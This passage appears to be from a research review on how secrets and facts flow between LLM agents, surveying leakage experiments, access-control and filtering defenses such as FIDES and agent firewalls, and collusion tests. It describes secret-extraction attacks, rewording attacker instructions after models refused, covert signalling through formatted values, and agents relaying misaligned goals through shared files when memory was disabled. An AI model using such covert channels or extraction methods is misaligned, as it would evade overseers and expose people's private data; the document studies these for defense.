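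Denning's rules ignore wording, so a language model cannot get past them by paraphrasing, as it can with a text filter. It is harder to apply the rules more finely, so that A could share some of what it writes. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* describes a way to inspect a program before it runs and prove that its non-confidential results do not depend on confidential data, but a language model has no readable line of code handling Lee's salary to inspect. It is safer to assume that everything the model writes could depend on everything in its context. Some experimental agent systems enforce this by labelling data and tracking the labels outside the model. A designer who also needs ordinary notes written would do better to give that work to another agent that never sees the payroll.

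Agents can also infer secrets from information they are allowed to have. C might find Lee's grade in the staff directory and the pay range for that grade in a job advertisement, and so estimate Lee's salary without receiving anything from the payroll. This doesn't violate noninterference, because C would reach the same estimate if A did nothing. Brewer and Nash assume that disguised company data doesn't reveal which company it came from. That assumption is probably less safe when the reader is a language model that can compare many documents and draw on its training.

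The guarantees cover only listed channels. Rushby's proof assumes that what an agent observes depends only on what the access table lets it read, and that the agent changes only what the table lets it write. The proof therefore doesn't cover an unlisted channel such as a shared calendar. Lampson calls channels "covert" if they were never intended for communication, such as a program's effect on the computer's workload. Denning explicitly leaves these out of her model. Lampson doubts that there is any rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

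Lampson suggests limiting how much information a leftover channel can carry when closing it completely would take too many resources. How well this works depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per minute, a ten-megabyte payroll file would take about 150 years to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key would take just over two hours. A signal to start a plan the agents have already agreed on needs only one bit.

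## Experiments that follow facts and secrets from agent to agent

An access table shows where information could go. To find out where language-model agents actually send it, researchers give one agent a fact that the others lack, let the group work, and then search what the other agents receive or write. The results depend heavily on how they search. Some researchers look for an exact string, some look for a close paraphrase, and some ask another language model whether a message reveals the fact.

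### Facts that agents were free to share

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Dynamic Diffusion Process of LLM-based Agents under Information Asymmetry*, simulated a small community in which news arrived unevenly. Its five original characters, including a bartender, a digital artist and a philosopher, came from *Generative Agents* (2023), a simulation of a town with 25 language-model inhabitants. All five ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In each of ten rounds, an agent could message any other agent or a new character it invented.

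The experimenters planted a text of about 50 words. It concerned either gossip about other people, a public policy, a legal case or something in which the agents had a stake. They sent it to all five agents at once, to one agent only, or to one more agent each round until all five had it. They then measured three things:

- The "information gap" is, despite its name, the share of all agents that know the planted text, so it corresponds to reach.
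- The "diffusion gap" is the share of agents that have passed the text on.
- Retention is the number of rounds for which the text stays in circulation.

A message counted as passing on the text if software that compares the meaning of sentences rated the two as more than 80% similar.

The gap between how many agents knew the text and how many passed it on was largest for gossip about other people, which many agents received but few repeated. A smaller share of agents passed the text on when it reached the five agents one by one than when all five got it in the first round.

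Over 48 simulations, the agents invented 304 new characters. 42% of them appeared in runs where only one agent had received the text, compared with 28% where all five got it at once and 30% where it arrived gradually. So giving the text to only one agent didn't stop the group from adding new characters. But new characters received a near-copy of the planted text only when it concerned the agents' own interests or a public policy, and there were seven times as many such cases for the agents' interests as for the policy. None received the gossip or the legal case.

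Reach can fall in this set-up even if no agent forgets anything. If five agents know the text and invent five characters without telling them, reach drops from 100% to 50%. The 80% threshold misses short messages that carry only the main point, such as "there's a grant you should apply for". In early trials, the agents repeated themselves from round to round, with an average similarity of 0.80 between consecutive actions. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a procedure that ranks incoming messages by sender, novelty and past contact, which lowered the average to 0.57. Agents without this procedure would probably send more repetitive messages.

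*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (2026), by Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, tracks information that the group needs to finish a job, whereas nobody in that community needed the planted text. The benchmark includes 232 tasks in software and data engineering in which one agent starts with an identifier, such as the name of a data source, that should reach the last agent word for word. The score is the deepest layer of the network at which the identifier still appears, divided by the network's depth. If it survives three of four hand-offs, the score is 75%.

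Average scores varied widely by model. Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B scored 94.0%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored between that and GPT 4.1 mini's 80.3%, and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6%.

The network's topology also affected how well the identifier survived. With GPT 4.1 mini, the survival score was about 96–100% in networks where agents could get the identifier directly from the source, 78% in branching trees, and 50% in networks where several branches merge.

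Mazumder and colleagues illustrate the problem with three agents preparing a software release. A configuration manager passes on the name of a verified software image. A security auditor, working from different information, names a different image. The deployment engineer combines the two reports into a valid file that passes every check but omits the verified image.

When Mazumder and colleagues compared single hand-offs, those in merging networks lost the identifier 1.6 times as often as those in a chain for Llama and 5.0 times as often for Qwen, so longer paths do not explain the difference. An agent with one input can pass it along, but an agent with three has to reconcile them and tends to drop what only one contains. Adding links can therefore reduce or increase losses, because a direct link from the source saves hand-offs but every extra input gives the receiving agent more information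 it might leave out.

Mazumder and colleagues wanted realistic workflows, so they gave each task its own topology. Merging networks and chains were therefore tested on different tasks, and although the comparison balances subject and difficulty, some of the gap may come from the tasks. Exact matching also counts any paraphrase as a loss, which suits an identifier but would be too strict for a plan.

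To measure uptake, a separate set of tasks gave one agent a false statement at the start, and a language model judged whether later responses endorsed or relied on it. With GPT 4.1 mini, 17.7% of those responses did, compared with 40.3% with Llama.

### Secrets in ordinary work

Secrets can leak without anyone trying to extract them. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent its user a harmless appointment confirmation but included the patient's complete medical record in its message to the agent that verified the booking.

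To measure how often agents leak private information, the researchers wrote 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. The typical task came with 29 private fields, three of which experts judged necessary. Any other field that appeared in a channel counted as a leak, even if one agent sent it only to its partner. A coordinator agent and a worker agent carried out each task, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B or Mistral Large. The experiment produced 4,979 usable runs.

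At least one unneeded field appeared in the agents' messages in 68.8% of runs, in shared memory in 46.7% and in the final output in 27.2%. A single agent doing the same tasks leaked in 43.2% of its final outputs. Splitting the work seems to have reduced leaks in the final output while exposing more data along the way, although El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinator's more structured instructions may account for some of the reduction.

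In 41.7% of all runs, sensitive information leaked into a message or the memory but not into the final output. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this figure as the share of violations that a check of final outputs would miss. The share is actually higher, about three in five, because only 68.9% of runs leaked anywhere.

Every run that leaked through memory also leaked through a message or the final output, so removing only the shared memory would not have lowered the number of leaking runs. That might be different in longer projects, where an agent can open a note weeks after somebody wrote it.

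Half the tasks involved no attacker. In the rest, someone had tampered with outside material such as web pages, or had compromised a tool or an agent. The attacks made almost no difference to leaks in messages, which occurred in 69.3% of runs without an attacker, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one. El Yagoubi and colleagues also report message leaks of 28–35% in a smaller test of four software frameworks. They attribute the lower rate to the absence of attacks, but the larger test doesn't support that explanation, because messages leaked about as often in its runs without an attacker.

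The choice of model mattered far more, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaking information in messages in 28.1% of runs and Mistral Large in 96.2%. All five models leaked more in messages than in final outputs.

These rates, including the 68.8%, measure unnecessary sharing inside a team that works for one organisation, not leaks to outsiders. El Yagoubi and colleagues regard this sharing as a breach of the principle that staff and systems should see only the data they need, and as a risk if someone later compromises an agent or reads the logs.

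### What happens when more agents join

A secret can't spread far between only two agents, so Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, took 485 of the same scenarios and added agents that had no permission to see the secret. They arranged seven agents in a star around a coordinator, or in a hierarchy with a root, two sub-coordinators and four workers. They also tested groups of four, seven and ten in which every agent could message every other. The main tests used the model Qwen3-32B and LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. A scenario counted as a leak if the secret reached at least one of the added agents.

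| Group | Secret reached an added agent (no attacker) |
|---|---|
| Two agents | 0% (none added) |
| Star of seven | 35.3% |
| Fully connected, four | 45.6% |
| Fully connected, seven | 44.1% |
| Fully connected, ten | 44.7% |
| Hierarchy of seven | 49.9% |

The strongest attacker raised the highest figure to only 52.2%. The 0% for two agents is true by definition, so it does not show that pairs kept secrets. Ogundoyin and Ikram also counted leaks in any channel and found them in 60.6–62.8% of scenarios across all groups. Adding agents mainly changed who received the secret.

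Groups of ten agents leaked the secret no more often than groups of four, although they had eight unauthorised members rather than two. If each unauthorised agent had the same independent chance of receiving the secret, the result for four agents would imply a rate of about 91% for ten. The observed rate was 44.7%, which suggests that whether the secret came up in the messages at all mattered more than how many agents might hear it. But the measure stops at the first unauthorised recipient, so it doesn't distinguish a leak to one unauthorised agent from a leak to all eight.

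Leak rates varied more between models than between topologies. Across the larger groups, GPT-5-mini leaked to an added agent in 57.1–65.8% of scenarios, Llama 3.3 70B in 21.4–23.5% and Gemini-3.7-Flash in 9.3–11.5%. Qwen was the only model that leaked clearly more in the hierarchy than in the other topologies. Gemini's rate depended heavily on the type of information. In the hierarchy, it forwarded structured items such as phone numbers and salaries at most 3.7% of the time, but internal notes 36.4% of the time and criminal histories 63.6% of the time.

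Leakage also depended on the software connecting the agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram repeated the topology test with AutoGen, a framework in which agents exchange messages, and compared leakage in the hierarchy by distance from the agent that first had the secret. AutoGen leaked in 34.0% of scenarios when an added agent was one step from that agent, and in 2.8% when every added agent was at least two steps away. The corresponding figures for LangGraph were 55.9% and 60.3%, so greater distance did not reduce leakage there.

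A likely reason is that LangGraph keeps a shared record that later agents can read, while in AutoGen each agent along the way has to repeat the secret. Ogundoyin and Ikram caution that the two frameworks also differ in scheduling and in how they control each run.

In another comparison, they ran the scenarios on eight frameworks, each with its usual way of coordinating agents. Leak rates ranged from 0.29% for Google's ADK to 43.38% for AutoGen. Some of the systems that looked safer were also less accurate. LlamaIndex, which had a leak rate of 0.50%, correctly reproduced checkable values only 36% of the time. This comparison covers every channel, including tool calls and files, and a secret can appear in many of those without travelling far between agents. That may explain why AutoGen had the highest leak rate here even though it passed secrets to added agents less often than LangGraph did.

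In conversations of up to 20 turns, about 60% of first disclosures in messages, outputs, logs and files happened between the first and third turns. When one agent asked another to confirm a particular value, such as whether someone's salary was £62,000, the reply gave the secret away in 25.9% of turns, compared with at most 2.7% for any other type of turn. Some of these replies would only have confirmed a guess, since the question already contained a possible answer.

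Ogundoyin and Ikram also checked whether two agents could work out a secret that neither had alone by pooling what they had seen. Software flagged 503 possible cases among 172,949 pairs, and a manual check rejected all of them. So in these scenarios, secrets spread because an agent stated them. The scenarios were not built around clues that reveal a secret only in combination, so the result is little evidence of whether an agent could, for example, estimate a salary from a staff directory and a job advertisement.

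### When one agent is trying to extract the secret

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, put a deliberate attacker in a group of agents. Another agent, the target, had a private document, such as an adoption certificate, containing personal details. The task was a general question that could be answered without those details, but they told the attacker to gather information as though the task required it. An earlier version of the instructions openly told the attacker to steal personal data, but the models often refused. Two to four other agents simply cooperated on the task.

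The experimenters tried six topologies with four, five and six agents. In each round, an agent saw its own notes and its neighbours' latest responses, then wrote a new response. After at most ten rounds, the experimenters counted how many of the 104 private details appeared in the attacker's last message or could be inferred from it by a judge model. They did not count details that the attacker had received but left out of that message, so the figures understate how much reached the attacker.

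With six agents, the attacker recovered these percentages of the details:

| Topology | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Star with outer ring | 23.6 | 15.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Star | 23.2 | 16.4 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Circle | 17.0 | 12.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Tree | 15.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Chain | 13.0 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 4.1 |

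With Llama and DeepSeek, the fully connected network leaked the most and the chain the least. The two GPT models leaked so little that the order is unclear, and with GPT-4o mini the tree leaked the most. The GPT results also varied by up to three percentage points between repetitions, more than most of the differences between topologies.

Distance explains most of the pattern with Llama. In a six-agent chain with the target at one end, each extra link between attacker and target halved, on average, the share of details the attacker recovered. An attacker next to the target recovered 21.8%, and attackers placed successively further away recovered 13.5%, 6.4%, 3.5% and, at the far end, 1.3%.

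Across all the placements in which target and attacker were neighbours on the chain, leakage averaged 25.0%, almost the same as in the fully connected group. Extra links therefore increased the number of neighbouring pairs but did not make neighbours leak more to one another.

The averages also depend on how much weight each placement gets. In the star, Liu and colleagues weight three cases equally: target at the centre (30.8%), attacker at the centre (26.0%) and both on the outside (12.8%). If positions in a six-agent star were random, both would be on the outside two times in three, and the average would be 18.0% instead of the published 23.2%. Weighting the circle's placements the same way raises its average from 17.0% to 19.2%, above the star's. A star is thus fairly safe if the designer can be sure neither the secret nor the attacker will be at the centre, and a poor choice otherwise.

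Leaks rose quickly over the first two or three rounds and then levelled off, as in the conversations without an attacker. Shortening the interaction from ten rounds to five would have prevented few leaks. Dates, times and places leaked most easily. Names rarely leaked, and official identifiers such as social security numbers almost never did. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training.

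Each agent in this experiment had to restate a detail before the next could see it. The protection from distance may therefore resemble what Ogundoyin and Ikram saw with AutoGen, and it could disappear if all the agents read from one shared record.

### A filter that checks who is receiving

Ordinary privacy filters remove whatever looks sensitive, including data that the receiving agent needs. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter called RECONS that finds sensitive values in a message and checks whether the receiving agent is allowed to have them. Permitted values go through unchanged. The filter replaces each of the others with an encrypted number in the same format, a consistent false name or vaguer wording, and deletes the value if none of these works.

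The RECONS filter was tested on 405 scenarios that were not used to develop it. Without a filter, 96.7% of the occurrences of information that needed protection remained accessible to an unauthorised recipient. RECONS reduced this to 29.25%. A filter that deletes everything it detects reduced it slightly further, to 28.3%, but kept only 20.5% of permitted disclosures, compared with 94.1% for RECONS.

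That comparison rests on few cases, because only 10 of the 405 scenarios contained anything an agent was allowed to share. The results also list 0% of permitted disclosures as surviving when there was no filter, which is hard to understand, since nothing would have removed them. A simpler version of RECONS, which used a fixed list of shareable fields and ignored the recipient, kept 100% of permitted disclosures and left 29.81% of disclosures that weren't permitted exposed. On these scenarios, checking the recipient prevented about half a percentage point of leakage and blocked about six percentage points of legitimate sharing. Checking the recipient is a sensible idea, but this test can't show that it helps much.

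In 95.5% of the remaining leaks, the filter failed to detect that the value was sensitive. It left 17.6% of names and addresses exposed, compared with 55.7% of information that is sensitive only because of its meaning, such as a legal strategy. The filter also requires a known recipient, which only direct messages and reads from memory provide, not log entries or tool calls.

Ogundoyin and Ikram tried a stricter rule that also blocked a value if its recipient had any path to an unauthorised agent. The rule blocked 14 of 17 permitted disclosures. Like the marking procedure for access tables, it treats every possible path as one that agents would use, so it also blocks information that the recipient would not have passed on.

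### Why agents share both too little and too much

These findings seem to contradict each other. GPT 4.1 mini carried a needed identifier only halfway through merging networks, yet in more than two thirds of runs, pairs of agents exchanged private data they didn't need.

Part of the contradiction comes from how the studies count survival and leaks. An identifier survives only if it gets through every hand-off intact, whereas a secret counts as leaked if it appears once, in any wording, usually one step from the source. Suppose each agent passes on any given item 70% of the time. A secret would then leak in 70% of runs after one hand-off, but a needed identifier would make it through four hand-offs in only 24% of runs.

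The chance of a leak also depends on the number of secrets, so an agent can be quite likely to leak at least one secret and still unlikely to leak any particular one. The typical task in El Yagoubi and colleagues' benchmark had 26 fields that nobody needed to share. If each had an independent 4.4% chance of appearing in a message, at least one would do so in 69% of runs, which is about the rate they found. Real fields tend to leak together, so the true rate per field is probably higher, but it could still be far below 69%.

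The rest seems to depend on how agents select what to pass on. Zhang and colleagues' agents favoured news that concerned them. In the merging networks, agents dropped information that only one source had mentioned, and Gemini forwarded narrative details far more readily than account numbers. None of these habits depends on what the recipient needs or is allowed to know. The scheduling agent includes a medical history because it can look relevant to an appointment, and the deployment engineer leaves out the name of a software image because it looks like one detail among many.

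Mazumder and colleagues tested the same four models for over-sharing and under-sharing, and Llama 3.1 8B did worst on both. It had the lowest survival score, meaning it lost the most needed information, and it repeated the largest share of private strings from one task in the output of the next, at 4.9%. This suggests that the two failures are not opposite ends of one scale, but the evidence is thin. The other models repeated between 2.6% and 4.7%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The two scores also come from different tasks, and none of these studies measured both failures in the same run.

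A designer therefore can't expect to fix both problems by adding or removing links. Connecting every agent directly to the source would help preserve needed facts but would also put every agent one step from the secrets.

### What small, scripted groups leave open

None of these experiments tests well whether informing fewer agents at the start reduces reach. Liu and colleagues always gave the secret to one agent. Zhang and colleagues compared one informed agent with five, but in a group that began with only five members. Groups this small can't be used to test the spread equation's prediction that the initial number matters much less when R is high. In a group of six, an agent that tells two others has already informed 40% of the rest.

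The scripts also narrowed what the agents could do. Ogundoyin and Ikram specified the type of each turn in advance and replaced live tools with fixed responses. Liu and colleagues fixed who could see whose messages for all ten rounds. The agents could not discover a shared tool that nobody had listed as a channel, or leave something in it for an agent that started work the next day.

Many of the models date from 2024, and models differ so widely that applying these leak rates to newer ones is risky. Two patterns seem more likely to hold for newer models because they appeared in more than one set-up. These are early rises followed by a plateau, and losses that grow with each retelling.

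The planted secrets were mostly useless to the agents that received them. Unlike an agent that finds an answer key, a booking agent gains nothing from a patient's diagnosis, so it has no reason to ask for it, keep it or tell others. The researchers who planted the secrets also recorded only disclosure, not whether a recipient changed its behaviour or joined others in using what it had learned.

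## Tests of access rules and filters as protection against leaks

In most of the leakage experiments, nothing stopped an agent from repeating what it knew. Several research groups have built systems that restrict what agents can read or send, and have tested some of them with and without the restrictions.

### Permissions on a shared memory

The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) finds that current software for connecting agents either gives all agents one shared memory store, which leaks private information, or gives each agent its own, which keeps it from learning from the others' work.

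Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, describe a store that falls between these extremes. An administrator keeps two lists, which can change at any time. One shows which agents each user may call on, and the other shows which resources each agent may open. Every memory entry carries a permanent record of when it was made, for which user, by which agents and from which resources. An agent working for a user can read an entry only if

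- the user may currently call on every agent that helped produce it, and
- the agent may currently open every resource that went into it.

Suppose agent A combines the payroll with the staff directory in a note on staffing costs. Agent B, which may open only the directory, can't read the note. If the administrator gives B access to the payroll on Monday and withdraws it on Friday, B can read the note only between those days. The rule must also cover notes based on that note. If A writes a second note from the first without reopening the payroll, the second must inherit the first one's record, or B will be able to read it.

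In tests with GPT-4o, five users who could all read everything made up to 61% fewer calls to outside resources than users with separate memories, and accuracy stayed above 90%. In another test, accuracy rose as the experimenters gradually granted permissions, then fell as they revoked them. Users reached only the agents and resources open to them at the time.

Rezazadeh and colleagues show that a permissioned memory can save work, but they don't show how well it prevents leaks. Their tests included no attacker trying to get around the rules, and one can't tell from a log of opened resources whether a forbidden fact reached someone through a stored note. They also warn that the language models in the system may occasionally breach its policies.

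Lin and colleagues describe a more direct test, MemLeak, in which a shared memory returned one simulated user's entries to another. Splitting the memory by user, filtering entries by owner, or checking the owner of each search result could block this kind of leak. *AIM* (2026) describes a similar design that applies the access rule in the search index, so one user's search can't return an entry marked as private to another, however the user words the request. The design still depends on the system marking the right entries as private.

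Stricter access rules can make an agent's memory less useful. The benchmark *GateMem* (2026) uses 91 long episodes and 2,218 hidden checks to test whether an agent serving several people gives useful answers, respects access limits and forgets what it is told to delete. These three goals were consistently in tension across a range of models and memory designs.

### Ranked messages and memories

*AgentSafe* (Mao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) assigns security levels to both agents and information. When one agent messages another, software compares their levels, and a language model helps check that the sender is who it claims to be. The recipient stores the message in a memory layer for its security level, or in a "junk" layer if it fails the checks.

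AgentSafe requires the sender's level to be at least as high as the recipient's. This stops low-ranked agents from giving instructions to high-ranked ones, but on its own it would let an agent with top clearance write to one with none, which the Bell–LaPadula rules forbid. Secrecy depends on a separate AgentSafe rule that information goes only to agents cleared for its level.

Mao and colleagues tested the system with six agents and one attacker. On one of their two datasets, these percentages of attacks failed:

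| Attack | Unprotected, turn 5 | Unprotected, turn 50 | AgentSafe, turn 5 | AgentSafe, turn 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | 34.2 | 27.9 | 80.7 | 55.2 |
| Authorisation mix-up | 50.3 | 55.0 | 85.9 | 82.5 |
| Information interference | 26.9 | 14.4 | 96.9 | 88.5 |
| Identity manipulation | 30.9 | 23.1 | 77.5 | 45.8 |

The first two attacks exploit the agents' relationships and clearance levels to obtain information. The other two plant misinformation or false identities in memory.

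AgentSafe helped in every case, but less in long conversations. Mao and colleagues report defence rates above 80% in their summary. Across both datasets, six of the eight results exceed 80% at turn 5, but only three do at turn 50. By then, 45% of the information-acquisition attacks in their table succeeded with AgentSafe, compared with 72% without it.

More generally, *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) found that access rules on individual agents failed to keep data apart when one agent could direct others.

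### One request through an information-flow system

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies information-flow control to a single agent. For example, a payroll manager might ask the agent to summarise a confidential salary review and email the summary to Lee.

1. The agent opens the review. Software outside the model labels the text with the people who may read it, who are the finance director and the payroll manager.
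2. If the text entered the model's context, everything the model wrote afterwards would need the same label. FIDES can avoid this by storing the text in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name.
3. The agent asks a second language model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. The software stores the summary in a new variable and gives it the review's label. If the summary also drew on a document that only the finance director and Lee may read, its label would list only the finance director, because a reader must be cleared for every source.
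4. The agent tries to email the summary to Lee. The software compares the recipient with the label, finds that Lee isn't listed and refuses to send it. It tells the agent, which can continue with the rest of its work.

FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted. This is meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. Under the strictest policy, the agent can't take a consequential action if untrusted text influenced the decision. In tests, Costa and colleagues hid only untrusted material in variables and relied on the final check to protect confidential material.

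### What the checks stopped and what they cost

The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) environments. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent with no checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with its checks on. When the experimenters turned the checks off but still hid untrusted text in variables, 21 attacks succeeded.

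The checks also blocked every attack on the basic agent, but left it unable to do much of its work. Without any attack, the agents completed these percentages of tasks:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks on average than the basic agent did under checks. But FIDES still completed only 50% of tasks on average, compared with 84% for the basic agent without checks.

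About two thirds of that drop remained with the checks turned off, largely because GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. Switching to o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%, so newer models would probably lose less. Some of the loss is harder to avoid because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

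The finding of zero successful attacks depends on accurate labels. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so the experimenters labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This meant they could not miss a field that an attacker would use, an advantage that a company labelling its own files would not have.

FIDES also guarantees less than noninterference. It tracks data that the agent copies or summarises, but not what the agent's actions reveal. If the agent books a meeting with an employment lawyer only when the salary review recommends redundancies, anyone who can see the calendar might guess what the review says. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive, because it would essentially stop an agent from writing anywhere public after reading anything secret.

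They also let designers release short answers from restricted data, such as a yes or no, as a limited form of declassification.

In CaMeL, a related system, the model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. Separate software runs the program, labels inputs by their origin and checks each tool call against a policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that some features of Python, including error handling, make it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a simpler language built for security.

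To protect a group of agents, the labels would also have to stay attached when one agent's output becomes another's input. Lin and colleagues describe two designs from 2026 that partly address this. MAPLE-Guard checks an entry when an agent moves it from private to shared memory, and again when another agent reuses it. MemLineage keeps signed records of each entry's sources and checks them before a sensitive action. MemLineage's guarantee fails if the software does not detect that one entry was based on another.

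Tracking information through every summary can also restrict access too much. Lin and colleagues report a test of LinEra, which deletes a source together with every memory based on it. Deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73% of the derived memories when a model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time. Confidentiality labels would probably spread in a similar way, since one secret sentence in a long session would restrict every note based on that whole session. Summarising fewer turns at a time should therefore make label-based rules less restrictive.

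### Filters between agents of different owners

Systems such as FIDES and CaMeL are designed for agents that can plan their actions from their own user's request. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, argue that an agent can't do this when it negotiates with an outside agent, because its next step depends on the other agent's answers. They place two filters, or "firewalls", around a user's assistant while it deals with a company's agent.

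One filter uses a language model to remove unnecessary detail from the user's personal data before the assistant receives it, following rules for the type of task. For a travel booking, it might turn a home address into "departing from the Paris area" and an exact age into "adult". This model never receives the outside agent's messages, so the outside agent can't persuade it to reveal more. RECONS instead filters a message after an agent has written it.

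The other filter converts incoming messages into a form with fixed fields, such as price per night and star rating. A language model fills in the form, and ordinary software then removes any field or value that the form doesn't allow. It also replaces names with codes such as "hotel_3", in case someone has hidden an instruction in a hotel's name. The form has no field for a sales pitch or a request for medical records, so these never reach the assistant.

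Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the filters against 864 attacks in travel, real estate and insurance. Averaged over the three domains, attackers obtained the private information they wanted from GPT-5 in 84.7% of attempts without the filters and 10.2% with them. Attempts to manipulate GPT-5's behaviour succeeded 60.4% of the time without the filters and 3.4% with them. Attackers still obtained private information from Claude Sonnet 4 in 16.8% of attempts with the filters, compared with 72.9% without them.

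For GPT-5 on travel tasks, the experimenters also tested each filter separately. The last column shows how much of the task the assistant completed during the privacy attacks:

| Filters in use | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Manipulation attacks that succeeded | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Personal data only | 29.3% | 30.8% | 98.8% |
| Incoming messages only | 20.7% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
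| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% | 95.6% |

Although the message filter doesn't remove any personal data, it reduced privacy leaks at least as much as the data filter did. Much of the leakage seems to have depended on what the outside agent could ask for and how it asked.

The filters reduced task completion only slightly, if at all. GPT-5's completion rate barely changed, Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 90.5% to 86.7%, and the other two models completed more tasks than before. However, the tests covered travel, property and insurance, where the fields are mostly predictable. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect the message filter to work less well for code generation or open-ended collaboration, which need more free text.

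Privacy attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against the two firewalls and 67.3% of the time against a simpler system that either passes on a piece of personal data unchanged or blocks it. The simpler system also had no filter for incoming messages, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from removing detail from personal data.

In nearly all the remaining privacy leaks, the assistant shared information the task needed, but in too much detail. For example, it disclosed "rock climbing and scuba diving" when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. Several vague details can also identify someone when combined, and the data filter doesn't check for this.

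### What guidance for organisations recommends

Reid and colleagues advise organisations whose agents deal with other organisations' agents, and their advice depends on how much governance the agents share. An organisation that runs every agent can set all the permissions itself. Organisations that share a platform need common rules and infrastructure. On the open internet, where there may be no common rules, an organisation should distrust unknown agents by default, and contain and verify every interaction.

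Some of the advice comes from managing people. Organisations should give each agent only the permissions its role requires, prevent any one agent from both starting and approving a consequential action, keep audit trails and vet suppliers. If an agent creates a helper, the helper should generally receive only some of its creator's permissions.

Reid and colleagues list possible controls for each type of failure and leave organisations to weigh the cost against the risk. They present the framework as a summary of existing research, and they consulted ten people about industry practice. The recommendations are therefore only as well tested as that research, in which Reid and colleagues acknowledge gaps. They also caution that some ways of overseeing agents depend on features of current models that may not last.

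Separating duties may also work less well for agents than for human staff, since copies of one model can share the same flaw.

### Whether blocking leaks also prevents collusion

None of these studies measured collusion among the agents. Rezazadeh and colleagues measured accuracy and the use of agents and resources. Mao and colleagues tested a group against one attacker, and Costa and colleagues tested a single agent against planted instructions. The firewall experiments involved two agents, but one was trying to exploit the other. An experiment on collusion would need agents that could gain by cooperating against a principal, and a comparison of their behaviour with and without the restriction.

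Protection against leaks should help against collusion that depends on a secret some of the agents aren't cleared to have, such as an answer key. It helps much less when the agents only need to agree on a plan, because FIDES's confidentiality rule, like the Bell–LaPadula rules, doesn't limit what agents with the same clearance discuss.

The firewalls would remove an open proposal to collude from an incoming message, but they let through false values in the required format. A price between €50.00 and €500.00 has 45,001 possible values, enough to carry about 15 bits. If the two agents had agreed on a code beforehand, the outside agent could signal the assistant with a single price. The assistant could answer in ordinary text, since the message filter checks only incoming messages.

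Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Das and colleagues (2026) gave agents misaligned goals through their instructions. The agents could store those goals in memory for a later agent to pursue. When the experimenters disabled the memory, some agents passed on the goals through shared files instead.

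## Collusion experiments that add or remove a channel or a memory

Researchers can test directly whether limiting communication limits collusion by running agents with and without a particular channel or memory and comparing their behavior. If the researchers also tell the agents to collude, the experiment shows what willing agents can do with a channel. To test whether a channel leads agents to collude, researchers need agents that received no such instruction.

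### A private channel inside a team

In one task from Nakamura and colleagues, six agents divide software tickets among themselves. Each agent knows its own skills and free hours. The agents discuss who should do what, and then each claims at most one ticket. The team earns points for every ticket claimed, with more for urgent ones. It loses points when an agent takes work it is badly suited to, or when two agents claim the same ticket.

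The researchers measure how far the team's score falls short of the best possible joint result, and call this shortfall regret. To see whether a coalition benefited, they also calculate regret for each agent. This is the number of points an agent could have gained by changing its own choice while everyone else kept theirs. A coalition's advantage is then

advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition.

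If two agents could each have gained 1 point by choosing differently, and the other four could each have gained 4, the pair's advantage is 3 points. Separately, a language model reads the agents' messages and rates them from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5.

In the main test, agents built on 19 different models first worked with a single public channel. The researchers then gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel as well. The agents' instructions stayed the same and never mentioned collusion.

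The private channel changed what the agents said more than what they did. The average collusion rating rose by 0.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31 points, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero or negative. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models. If the channel had no effect and increases and decreases were equally likely, it would rise in 11 or more models about a third of the time.

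Even the change in the messages may be harmless. The average rating rose by half a point, and a rating of 1 means very weak hints of collusion. In one private message, an agent told its partner which job it was taking and suggested that they avoid duplicating work. The team is supposed to coordinate this way, although the other agents couldn't see the message.

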